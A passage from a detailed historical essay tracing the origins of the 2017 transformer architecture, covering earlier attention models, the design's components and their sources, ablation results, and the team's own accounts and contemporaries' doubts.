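| LSTM with attention between the sentences | 252,000 | 83.5 |
| Matching LSTM, which compares the sentences word by word | 1.9 million | 86.1 |
| LSTMN | 3.4 million | 86.3 |
| Decomposable attention | 382,000 | 86.3 |
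| Decomposable attention with attention inside each sentence | 582,000 | 86.8 |

The basic model matched the LSTMN's accuracy with about a ninth of the weights and no information about word order. Adding attention inside each sentence raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 50 test pairs. Parikh and colleagues suspected that some of the gain came from the extra layer of processing, because the added attention also fixed some errors that had nothing to do with word order.

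The LSTMN results also suggest that attention within a sentence adds little once a model can compare the two sentences. With 100 hidden units and no attention between the sentences, an LSTMN scored 81.5 and another group's LSTM scored 77.6. With attention between the sentences, the LSTMN scored 84.3 and an LSTM scored 83.5.

### A test that rarely needed word order

The SNLI result was strong evidence that attention could replace an LSTM on this test, but later work showed that the test was easier than it appeared. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67 per cent of SNLI right, compared with 34 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The paid workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the answers. For example, words like "nobody" and "sleeping"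 often marked a contradiction.

When Gururangan and colleagues retrained the decomposable model, it scored 84.7 per cent overall but only 69.4 on the pairs the simple classifier got wrong. ESIM, an LSTM-based model, fell from 85.8 to 71.3. The clues inflated both scores by similar amounts, so they do not explain why attention did about as well as recurrence.

Insensitivity to word order was more specific to the decomposable model. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain the same words, and the basic model adds up its comparison vectors regardless of order, so it must give the same answer for both. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test with thousands of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. After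 training on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the decomposable model got almost all of them wrong.

ESIM also scored close to zero, although its LSTM reads the words in order. Even BERT, a later transformer with information about position, scored 0 per cent when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples supported the rule that a hypothesis follows if the premise contains all its words, and only 261 contradicted it. Training on such data does little to teach a model about word order, even if the model is able to learn it.

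In 2016, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that natural language inference was an easy case. Parikh and colleagues qualified their claim about the importance of comparing word pairs with "at least for this task". Translation was a harder test, because a translation system needs word order to distinguish who paid whom and must also put its own output in order.

### Thirty attention patterns for one sentence

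*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, March 2017) ran several attention operations side by side on sentences, an idea the Neural Turing Machine had used for sorting.

They wanted to represent a sentence of any length by a fixed quantity of numbers, without forcing an LSTM to carry everything to its last state. A two-way LSTM first produces a vector of 600 numbers for each word, and these vectors form the rows of a table H. The attention step is

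A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ Hᵀ))

M = A H

W₁ and W₂ are learned tables. W₂ has 30 rows, so A contains 30 sets of attention weights over the words, and M contains 30 weighted averages. Each row of W₂ acts as a query that stays the same for every sentence, whereas in the LSTMN and the decomposable model the queries come from the words.

These equations allow all 30 sets of weights to be identical. Lin and colleagues therefore added the penalty ‖A Aᵀ − I‖² to the loss, which is the sum of the squared entries of A Aᵀ − I. Each entry of A Aᵀ is the dot product of two sets of weights, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If two sets each put all their weight on one word, their dot product is 0 when the words differ, which adds no penalty, and 1 when the words are the same, which adds a penalty of 2.

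The penalty helped on some tasks. When predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, the model scored 64.2 per cent with the penalty and 61.7 without it. An LSTM that took the highest value of each number across the words scored 62.0, so the 30 sets of weights gave no advantage until the penalty made them differ. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 2,000 reviews. The gain was smaller when predicting the ages of Twitter users, 80.5 per cent against 79.3, and there was no clear gain on SNLI.

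On SNLI, the model scored 84.4 per cent, about a point more than a comparable two-way LSTM but below the decomposable model. Lin and colleagues had deliberately encoded each sentence separately, so their model could not match words across the two. Using several sets of attention weights clearly worked better than using one, and any number between 10 and 30 worked about equally well. But each representation contained 18,000 numbers, so the next layer of the SNLI model needed 72 million weights.

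The 30 patterns resemble the transformer's attention heads, which also run side by side on the same text. But each transformer head computes its own queries, keys and values from the words, and every word gets a new vector. Lin and colleagues used attention only once, to condense a sentence that an LSTM had already processed.

### Attention over the summary so far

In May 2017, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, by Paulus, Xiong and Socher, used self-attention in a system that generated text. Neural summarisers of the time often repeated phrases in longer summaries, so Paulus and colleagues let the decoder attend to its own earlier states as well as to the article. The score between the current state hₜ and an earlier state hᵢ is hₜ · (W hᵢ), the "general" formula from the 2015 translation experiments. A softmax turns these scores into weights for averaging the earlier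 states. The decoder uses this average, its current state and the weighted average from the article to choose the next word.

The encoder and decoder were still LSTMs, and the decoder had a single layer. Unlike the LSTMN, the summariser added attention on top of the LSTM without changing its equations. Paulus and colleagues considered this simpler and easier to use with other recurrent networks.

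ROUGE-1 scores a summary by the overlap between its words and those of a human-written one. Attention over earlier output raised the score from 37.86 to 38.30 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but lowered it from 44.26 to 43.86 on articles from the New York Times. The gain came from longer summaries, and the New York Times summaries were shorter on average. The system also had a rule against repeating any three-word sequence, which may have left less repetition for the attention to prevent.

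Training the system directly to raise a ROUGE score produced a much larger gain, to 41.16 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but human raters found those summaries much less readable. The results gave little reason to think that attention over a system's own output could replace its LSTM.

### The combination nobody had published

| Model | Recurrence removed? | Self-attention layers stacked? | Several attention patterns per layer? | Generates text? |
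|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMN, Cheng and colleagues, January 2016 | No | Yes, up to three | No | Predicts the next word; decoder tested only on classification |
| Decomposable attention, Parikh and colleagues, June 2016 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sentence embedding, Lin and colleagues, March 2017 | No | No | Yes, 30 | No |
| Summariser, Paulus and colleagues, May 2017 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transformer, Vaswani and colleagues, June 2017 | Yes | Yes, six in each half | Yes, eight | Yes |

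Each of the transformer's four features appears in at least one earlier model, but none of those models stacked self-attention layers without recurrence. The decomposable model was a short step from doing so, because its self-attention turns a list of word vectors into another list of the same length, and a second round could have started from the output of the first. The convolutional translator already had stacked layers, no recurrence and a decoder that produced translations, but it used convolution to relate the words within each sentence.

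Stacking layers helped. When Vaswani and colleagues cut their standard model from six layers to two, its BLEU score on development data fell from 25.8 to 23.7. With six layers but only one attention head in each, it scored 24.9. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of depth, because removing layers also cut the number of weights from 65 million to 36 million, while reducing the number of heads left the amount of computation the same.

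Earlier experiments gave little reason to stack self-attention layers. Self-attention had added half a point on SNLI and had given mixed results in summarisation, and only the LSTMN, which kept its recurrence, had gained much from extra layers. Stacking was not an automatic choice even after the transformer appeared. Three months later, *DiSAN* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) cited the transformer and introduced a sentence encoder built entirely from attention. It presented the absence of stacked attention blocks as an advantage because this saved weights and computation.

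## The 2017 design and where each part came from

The standard transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues call the base model, has six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, and uses vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one of the same length. A softmax at the top of the decoder gives the probabilities for the next word.

### Words and positions

The model splits words into fragments, as Google's LSTM translator did, and uses a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 fragments for English and German. A translator usually needs three tables of fragment vectors, one for the source text, one for the translation so far and one for scoring the next fragment. Press and Wolf had shown in 2016 that a language model could use the same table for its input and output. The transformer uses one table for all three. The table holds about 19 million numbers, so sharing it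 saves about 38 million weights in a model that has 65 million. The model multiplies the input vectors by √512, or about 22.6. The team gave no reason for this, but it makes the fragment vectors larger relative to the position vectors, which the model adds next.

Without position vectors, self-attention ignores order. Shuffling the source sentence would shuffle the encoder's output vectors in the same way but leave each of them unchanged. The position vector for place pos consists of 256 pairs of numbers, and pair i is

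PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

with i running from 0 to 255. The first pair repeats about every 6.3 positions and the last about every 60,000. If the vectors had only four numbers, positions 1, 2 and 3 would be (0.84, 0.54, 0.01, 1.00), (0.91, −0.42, 0.02, 1.00) and (0.14, −0.99, 0.03, 1.00). The first two numbers distinguish neighbouring words, and the last two change slowly over hundreds of words.

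The team chose these waves because a single set of weights can turn any position's vector into the next one's. For example, sin(pos + 1) equals 0.54 sin(pos) + 0.84 cos(pos) at every position. They expected this property to help the model learn to attend to, say, the previous word, wherever it was in the sentence. They also hoped the formula would work on sentences longer than any in the training data. Gehring and colleagues had used a table of learned position vectors, which limits sentence length because it has no entry beyond its last position.

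The same formula appears in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation* (Kaiser, Gomez and Chollet, 2017), published in the same month. The paper's translator, SliceNet, uses convolution to relate the words of a sentence. SliceNet is not an independent source for the formula, because Kaiser and Gomez were also among the transformer's eight designers and the two systems shared a code library.

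### Scaled dot-product attention

With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the attention step is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of entries in each query and key, 64 in the base model. For a 50-word sentence, Q Kᵀ is a table of 50 by 50 scores, one for every query with every key. The softmax works on each row separately, and multiplying by V then gives the weighted averages for all the words together. A graphics processor can do nearly all of this as two large matrix multiplications. That was the team's reason for preferring dot products to the additive score, which is about as complex in theory but much slower in practice.

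Apart from the division by √d_k, the formula is dot-product attention, which Luong and colleagues had tested in translation in 2015. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling is the only difference, but they cite Luong's paper only in a list of work on recurrent models. Britz and colleagues had already used the terms "query" for the decoder's state and "key" for the encoder's state in March 2017.

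Britz and colleagues also found that multiplicative attention performed poorly with long vectors, which is the problem the scaling addresses. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors produce dot products too large for the softmax. Suppose the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of a query entry and a key entry also has variance 1, so the sum of 64 such products has variance 64 and a standard deviation of 8. If two keys' scores differ by one standard deviation, the softmax gives them weights in the ratio e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the ratio to e, or about 2.7 to 1.

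Such lopsided weights make it hard for the network to learn. With two keys and a gap of 8 between their scores, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, and raising the lower score by 0.1 shifts only about 0.00004 of the weight. With a gap of 1, the same increase shifts 0.02. Without scaling, the gradient therefore carries almost no information about whether more attention to the lower-scoring word would have helped.

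The scaling is a small fix to a known formula and follows from a textbook rule about the variance of a sum. A researcher who had read Britz and colleagues' results could have derived it quickly. The base model may not have needed it. Vaswani and colleagues report no test without the scaling, and in Britz and colleagues' tests unscaled multiplicative attention was nearly as good as additive on short vectors. SliceNet's published formula also divides by the square root of the vector length, but outside the softmax, so it shrinks the output without making the attention weights more even.

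### Eight heads

Averaging loses information. In "The actor paid the judge", the new vector for "paid" should record both who paid and who received the money. Suppose a single attention step gives half the weight to "actor", with the value (4, 0), and half to "judge", with the value (0, 4). The result is (2, 2), and swapping the two values would not change it. Two attention steps can keep the values separate. One returns (4, 0), the other returns (0, 4), and joining them gives (4, 0, 0, 4).

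The base model runs eight such attention steps, or heads, side by side:

headᵢ = Attention(X Wᵢ^Q, X Wᵢ^K, X Wᵢ^V)

MultiHead(X) = [head₁, …, head₈] W^O

Here X contains the vectors of all the words. Each head has its own three tables, which reduce a vector of 512 numbers to a query, key and value of 64 numbers each. Joining the eight outputs gives 512 numbers again, and the table W^O mixes them. Because each head works with vectors an eighth as long, eight heads need about as much computation as one full-width head.

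Vaswani and colleagues cite no precedent for the heads. The closest in their reference list is the sentence embedding by Lin and colleagues, which needed a penalty on some tasks to keep its 30 attention patterns from duplicating one another. The transformer has no such penalty, yet its heads learned to do different things. In the fifth encoder layer, several heads connected the verb "making" with "more difficult", a distant phrase that completes it, and two others appeared to link "its" to the word it referred to.

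Uszkoreit gives an example of two English sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other. The French nouns differ in gender, so the correct translation of "it" depends on which noun is meant. One head in the English-to-French transformer divided its attention between the two nouns differently in each sentence. The transformer translated both sentences correctly, but the Google Translate model of the time did not. The team selected these examples, so they illustrate what a head can learn but not how often heads are this easy to interpret.

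### The rest of a layer

After attention, each word's vector goes through a small feed-forward network:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

W₁ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ reduces the result back to 512. The network applies the same weights to each position separately, so information passes between words only in the attention steps. It has about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as an attention step. In the whole base model, the feed-forward networks have about 25 million weights and the attention steps about 19 million.

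The team cites no source for this part either, but a nearly identical network had appeared five months earlier. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Shazeer and six co-authors, describes an LSTM translator that sends each word through four specialised subnetworks, selected from as many as 2,048. Each subnetwork has 512 inputs, one hidden layer of 2,048 units with the same zero-or-positive function, and 512 outputs. Each transformer layer has one such network, which processes every word.

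In an appendix to one version of the transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues point out that the feed-forward network closely resembles attention. It computes the dot product of its input with 2,048 stored vectors (the keys), sets negative results to zero, and uses the rest to weight a sum of 2,048 other stored vectors (the values). Reading a fast weight memory works the same way, except that its keys and values come from the current text, while those in the feed-forward network are permanent weights. Vaswani and colleagues tried replacing the feed-forward networks with multi-head attention over learned keys and values, keeping the number of weights the same. Two versions scored 25.5 and 25.9 BLEU on development data, against 25.8 for the base model, but each training step took about 30 per cent longer.

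A residual connection and layer normalisation surround each attention step and each feed-forward network:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

The residual connection comes from the image-recognition network that He and colleagues published in 2016, and layer normalisation comes from a paper by Ba, Kiros and Hinton of the same year. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Learned numbers then rescale and shift the result. This keeps the vectors in a similar range however many layers have added to them.

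The transformer's arrangement was one of several reasonable options in mid-2017, and other translation models had handled the same problem differently. Gehring and colleagues multiplied the sum at each residual connection by √0.5, which halves its variance, and chose the starting weights carefully. SliceNet combined residual connections with layer normalisation, but normalised each layer's output before the addition instead of after it.

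### The decoder and its mask

A decoder layer has three steps, one more than an encoder layer. It applies self-attention to the translation so far, attends to the encoder's final vectors, and then runs a feed-forward network. In the second step, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder. This is Bahdanau's arrangement, repeated in every decoder layer as Gehring and colleagues had done.

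Because the decoder trains on all the words of a translation in parallel, it must not use the words it is supposed to predict. The team shifted the decoder's input by one place and added a mask. To learn "la maison blanche", the decoder receives a start symbol, "la" and "maison". At the position of "la", it has to predict "maison". The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e raised to minus infinity is 0, those positions get no weight, and each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. In a 50-word translation, the mask removes 1,225 of the 2,500 scores.

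Convolutional decoders already followed the same rule, and applying it to attention took nothing more than a change to the table of scores.

### Steps, paths and arithmetic

For a sentence of n = 50 words and vectors of d = 512 numbers, Vaswani and colleagues' three measures of a layer come out as follows:

| Layer | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two words | Growth of computation | Rough multiplications |
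|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 1 | 1 | n² d | 1.3 million |
| Recurrent | 50 | 50 | n d² | 13 million |
| Convolution, window of 3 | 1 | 25 | 3 n d² | 39 million |
| Self-attention limited to 10 nearby words | 1 | 5 | 10 n d | 0.3 million |

By this count, self-attention needs less computation than recurrence when a sentence has fewer words than each vector has numbers. With 5,000 words, it would need about ten times as much as recurrence. The team proposed the limited form of self-attention for very long sequences but had not yet tested it.

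The formulas understate the computation in self-attention because they leave out the tables that produce the queries, keys, values and final output. These tables take another 4 n d² multiplications, or about 52 million for this sentence. The formulas also simplify the recurrent layer, since an LSTM's gates and memory need eight tables of the same size. For sentences of ordinary length, the advantage of self-attention therefore comes mainly from its parallel steps and short paths.

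### The training recipe

The learning rate determines how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. In the base model it follows the formula

rate = 512^(−0.5) × min(step^(−0.5), step × 4000^(−1.5))

The learning rate rises linearly to about 0.0007 at step 4,000, then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number, reaching about 0.00014 at step 100,000. The initial rise, called warm-up, limits how much the weights change while they are still close to random.

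The same learning-rate curve appears in the appendices of *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. For the language models, the rate rose for 1,000 steps and then fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. For the translation models, it rose for 2,000 steps and held steady for another 8,000 before falling. The transformer's formula also makes the rate depend on the number of dimensions in the model's vectors, so wider models train at lower rates.

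Two other borrowed methods reduce overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that do not carry over to new text. Dropout sets a random tenth of the numbers to zero at various places in the network during training, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Label smoothing trains the model to assign a little probability to words other than the correct one.

### The parts and their sources

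In the following table, "none cited" means that Vaswani and colleagues give no source for the part, and the nearest earlier use follows.

| Part | Earlier source | What the team changed | Was the change new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word vectors | Press and Wolf | One table for source, translation and output | A small extension |
| Position vectors | Gehring and colleagues | Fixed waves instead of learned vectors | Yes |
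| Dot-product attention | None cited for the formula; Luong and colleagues | Division by √d_k | Yes, in answer to a fault found by Britz and colleagues |
| Self-attention | Cheng, Parikh, Lin, Paulus and their colleagues | Stacked in six layers without recurrence, in a model that generates text | Yes |
| Several heads | None cited; Lin and colleagues | Separate queries, keys and values in each head, for every word | Largely |
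| Attention from decoder to encoder | Bahdanau, Wu, Gehring and their colleagues | Several heads in each layer | Only the heads |
| Feed-forward network | None cited; *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* | One network for all words, with no selection | No |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Layer normalisation | Ba, Kiros and Hinton | Applied after each residual addition | A choice of position |
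| Mask in the decoder | None cited; convolutional decoders | Applied to attention scores | A small adaptation |
| Warm-up | None cited; *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* | Rate tied to vector length | A small extension |

Most of the new entries adjust an already published part. Self-attention is the exception, because stacking it without recurrence changed the structure of the whole network.

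"Attention Is All You Need" gives the fewest citations for what the team borrowed from its own members. The feed-forward network and the learning-rate warm-up both match details in Shazeer's January 2017 paper, but Vaswani and colleagues cite that paper for its method of saving computation and for its scores. An automated researcher trying to assemble a transformer in early 2017 could have found both details, but they were in the appendices of a paper on a different subject.

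### Results and costs

The team also trained a big model, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, feed-forward layers of 4,096 units, 16 heads and 213 million weights. These are its results and the base model's, with the strongest earlier systems in the team's comparison:

| Model | English to German, BLEU | Operations | English to French, BLEU | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional translator | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
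| LSTM with specialised subnetworks | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Several convolutional translators combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big model scored 1.1 points higher than the base model on English-to-German translation, but used seven times the computation. It used slightly more than the LSTM with subnetworks, so its German result was a gain in quality for a similar amount of computation. Gehring and colleagues later revised some of their scores, and their best German combination rose to 26.43, which hardly changes the comparison.

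The team estimated the number of operations by multiplying the training time by the number of processors and an estimate of each processor's speed. Twelve hours on eight processors, each running at 9.5 trillion operations per second, comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The figures therefore measure processor time more than arithmetic, and they include the time a recurrent network's processors spend waiting. This is a sensible way to compare training requirements in practice, but it does not show that the transformer needs less arithmetic.

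The French results are less one-sided. The base model scored 38.1, lower than every earlier neural system in the team's table. Vaswani and colleagues offer no explanation, but the model may have trained too little on each sentence pair. The French training set had 36 million pairs and the German one 4.5 million, and the base model trained for 100,000 steps on each, so it trained on each French pair about an eighth as often. It may also have been too small to benefit from so much data. Only the larger model beat the best earlier single system on French, and it did so with about a fifth of the computation.

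Versions of "Attention Is All You Need" give different scores for the big English-to-French model. The conference proceedings version gives 41.0, while the abstract on the conference's website gives 41.1. The latest version gives 41.8 in its results table but 41.0 in the text. The comparison above uses 41.8. The choice affects the result, because a score of 41.0 would beat the earlier single models but not two ensembles, which scored 41.16 and 41.29.

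The team also tested a four-layer transformer on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Trained on only about 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100 on a measure of how accurately it identified phrases. A comparable earlier recurrent model had scored 88.3, and the best specialised parser trained on the same data had scored 91.7. The team had kept most of the translation model's settings, so the result was early evidence that the design could do more than translate.

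### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or changes one part of a model to see what it contributes. On English-to-German development data, where the base model scored 25.8, the main results were:

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| Four heads | 25.5 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Queries and keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
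| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 |
| Feed-forward layer of 1,024 units instead of 2,048 | 25.4 |
| Feed-forward layer of 4,096 units | 26.2 |
| Eight layers instead of six | 25.5 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |

Using a single head lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points, so multi-head attention was useful as well as largely new. The exact number of heads mattered less, and 8 and 16 did equally well. Shortening the queries and keys lowered the score by 0.7 points, so Vaswani and colleagues suggested that a more sophisticated way of comparing them than the dot product might work better.

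Learned position vectors performed about as well as the wave formula, with the same perplexity and a BLEU score within 0.1. The waves were chosen because they might work on sentences longer than those in training, which this test did not measure. Removing dropout, a technique that was several years old and unrelated to attention, reduced quality more than cutting the number of attention heads from eight to one.

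Vaswani and colleagues give one score for each variant and do not report how much scores varied between training runs. Earlier, Britz and colleagues had trained each model four times, and Gehring and colleagues had trained each three times. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in the transformer's table may therefore be due to chance. The eight-layer model had a lower BLEU score than the base model but a slightly better perplexity (4.88 against 4.92), so the table does not prove that extra layers were harmful.

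In its ablations, the team varied the size and number of the heads but never ran the most important comparison, which was to replace self-attention with convolution or recurrence while keeping everything else the same. Some of the lead over the convolutional translator could have come from label smoothing, the learning-rate schedule or averaging the weights from the last few saved copies of the model.

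SliceNet comes closest to that missing test. It shared the transformer's position formula, residual connections, layer normalisation and dot-product attention to the source, but it used convolution within each sentence. Kaiser and colleagues reported 26.1 BLEU from English to German with 348 million weights, while the base transformer scored 27.3 on the same test with 65 million. The 1.2-point gap suggests that self-attention was responsible for a good part of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it, because the two systems also differed in their dropout, their feed-forward layers and the way the decoder combined source and translation.

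## How the Google team arrived at the design, and how obvious it was

In a first-page footnote to their 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues listed who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the wave formula for positions. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried out many variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and his intern, Aidan Gomez, wrote a code library that made later experiments much faster. Most of the other testimony comes from interviews that the eight gave around 2024, when they were famous for the paper and most had founded companies, so some of it may make the events sound neater than they were.

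### From the proposal to a working translator

Uszkoreit remembers working on the idea from about 2014, while he was building a system to answer questions on Google's search page. He thought attention would suit parallel chips better than recurrence did. He persuaded a few colleagues to run experiments, which led to the decomposable attention model of 2016. It worked so well that his co-authors turned to using it in Google's products, first in search and later in advertising. Uszkoreit pointed out that they had tried it only on very short texts, but none of them wanted to take the research further.

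Uszkoreit found his next partner, Polosukhin, over lunch in 2016. Polosukhin's team had only milliseconds to answer a search query, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention as a fast method. Vaswani, who worked in the building next door and was looking for a big project, joined them. The three wrote a design document called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". The word "iterative" suggests that they planned from the start to apply self-attention repeatedly. None of the earlier models they later cited had done this without recurrence.

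Uszkoreit recalls that the new translator at first matched the best alternatives to LSTMs but was no better than LSTMs. A researcher who judged the idea only by these scores could reasonably have dropped it.

Shazeer joined the project in 2017 after overhearing Vaswani and Parmar discuss it near Kaiser's desk. In his interview with The Batch, he remembers the words as "Let's replace LSTMs with attention". He was already frustrated with LSTMs because they made poor use of the hardware. Working largely alone, he wrote his own version of the code from the basic idea, and it performed much better than the team's.

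It is unclear which of Noam Shazeer's changes made the difference. He joined after the first results, so the early version presumably lacked the three parts that the paper's footnote credits to him. The published ablations help only partly, because they test the multiple attention heads and the sinusoidal position encodings but not the scaling.

Training may have mattered as much as design. The NIPS 2017 conference published its three reviews of the paper. One reviewer had rebuilt the model and found that simple gradient descent, which works well for LSTMs, seemed to fail on the transformer, and that the learning-rate schedule really mattered. Shazeer had used a very similar schedule in his January 2017 paper, so his contribution probably included experience with training large networks. An automated researcher that trained a stack of self-attention layers with the usual LSTM settings might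 have got a poor score and wrongly concluded that self-attention doesn't work well. Uszkoreit similarly says that such mechanisms need very careful implementation to show any promise.

At the end, the team rushed to meet the conference deadline of 19 May. Gomez describes trying every combination of "tricks and modules", taking parts out and putting others in. Some puzzling results came from bugs, such as an improperly applied mask. A full training run of the base model took half a day, so each machine could test two variants a day. The English-to-French result came in about five minutes before the team submitted the paper, which may be one reason later versions give different scores for it.

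At a March 2024 panel reported by NVIDIA, Jones said the team had started throwing bits of the model away to see how much worse it would get, and to their surprise it got better. We can't tell from the published ablations which bits he meant, because they start from the model that remained. If Jones remembers correctly, some of the transformer's simplicity came from experiment rather than the original plan. An automated researcher could do that kind of work, since each step involves changing one part, training for half a day and comparing scores. It is harder to automate the persistence Uszkoreit needed to continue through two disappointments before there was anything worth tuning.

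### Doubts before and after publication

Uszkoreit's father, Hans, was a well-known computational linguist who had won two research awards from Google. According to his son, the two disagreed about a plan that discarded all the existing neural architectures. Mat Kelcey, the Google colleague who had first told Jones about self-attention, said he wasn't sure the transformer would work when Jones later described the project to him. He now calls this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life. Hans Uszkoreit and Kelcey both understood the idea, so their doubts are better evidence of how promising it looked than of how hard it was to think of.

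Many language researchers were unimpressed even after the results were published. In interviews with Quanta Magazine (2025), Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls a workshop in New York where Uszkoreit stressed that the model used no insights from linguistics, and he almost made fun of its arbitrary design decisions. She says most people there concluded that it was "all just hacks". R. Thomas McCoy, who wrote the 2019 test of word order with Pavlick and Tal Linzen, says his research team decided that summer that transformers would not last. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas found the paper interesting but still considers the transformer the wrong model of how language works. His student Nazneen Rajani thought it looked like a turning point, and suspects that Mooney was unenthusiastic because attention had been around for a while.

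Parmar remembers one positive review, one extremely positive review and one that amounted to "This is OK". The reports published by NIPS fit that description, and none of the three reviewers opposed the paper. The reviewer who had rebuilt the model called the paper a clear accept and wrote that many people were already trying to reproduce the results. This reviewer thought none of the techniques was "strikingly novel" in itself, but considered combining them and working out the details a major achievement. The second reviewer called the architecture entirely novel but asked for significance tests and results on long sentences. The third wrote a short, mild report.

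The first two opinions are compatible because one is about the parts and the other is about the whole. The first deserves more weight on difficulty, because it came from someone who had just tried to build the model with the paper and code at hand and had still struggled with settings the paper left out.

### Who else was close

If several groups arrive at the same idea independently, any capable researcher at the time could probably have found it. Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer on 12 June 2017, and several similar designs appeared that year, but the ones that built on the transformer aren't evidence either way about whether others would have found it.

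The closest independent design came twelve weeks earlier, on 21 March, from robotics. Duan and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, wanted a robot arm to stack between two and ten blocks after seeing a single demonstration. They started from Bahdanau's attention, which returns one vector of fixed size however many items it reads. With more blocks there is more to record, so they wanted as many outputs as inputs. In their "neighborhood attention", each block has a vector hᵢ and looks at all the blocks:

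qᵢ = W hᵢ and cⱼ = U hⱼ

sᵢⱼ = v · tanh(qᵢ + cⱼ)

rᵢ = Σⱼ softmax(sᵢⱼ) mⱼ

W and U are learned tables, and mⱼ contains block j's coordinates and its vector hⱼ. In the transformer's terms, qᵢ is the query, cⱼ the key and mⱼ the value. Another learned table combines the result rᵢ with block i's current vector hᵢ, its coordinates and the robot's state to give the block's new vector. That vector can go into another round of neighborhood attention, and each block can have several query heads.

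This is self-attention with separate queries and keys, several heads and stackable layers. It uses the additive score from 2014 instead of the dot product. Duan and colleagues also built a quite different network around it, with dilated convolutions to relate the moments of a demonstration and an LSTM cell elsewhere. They trained it on 140 block-stacking tasks and never tried it on language. Still, their argument from Bahdanau's attention to self-attention takes only a few sentences, so the mechanism itself was not hard to arrive at by early 2017.

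A week after the transformer, on 19 June, Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, described a network for predicting what many agents will do next, such as which chess piece will move or where footballers will run. Each agent takes a weighted average of the other agents' vectors. The weight that agent i gives to agent j is a softmax over −‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖², where a is a learned vector for each agent, so agents attend most to those with similar vectors. Multiplying out the square gives

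−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² = 2 aᵢ · aⱼ − ‖aᵢ‖² − ‖aⱼ‖²

The middle term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves dot-product attention with a penalty for long keys, although the same vector serves as both query and key.

Hoshen cites the transformer as concurrent work he had found online, and notes that it resembled his design but differed substantially in its details and application. The two came only a week apart, so his design counts as independent despite the citation. He had also arrived at attention without recurrence or convolution, but he used a single round of it and reported that more rounds did not help in his experiments.

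Both independent designs deal with things that have no set order, such as chess pieces, so a recurrent network was never the natural choice. For text, researchers had to give up recurrent networks, which worked well, and find another way to represent word order.

A month after the transformer paper, a strong group could still choose a design without attention. *Meta-Learning with Temporal Convolutions* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 11 July 2017) describes a network that learns new categories from a few examples, using a deep stack of dilated convolutions. With one labelled example for each of five handwritten characters, it classified 98.8 per cent of new examples correctly, compared with 78.1 per cent for a stacked LSTM. The first version has no attention layers and does not cite the transformer. The team noted that longer sequences need more layers, a limitation that self-attention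 would have removed. They thanked Yan Duan for comments on a draft, so they had contact with the robotics work. They added attention in a later version, renamed *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, but by then it was too late to count as an independent discovery.

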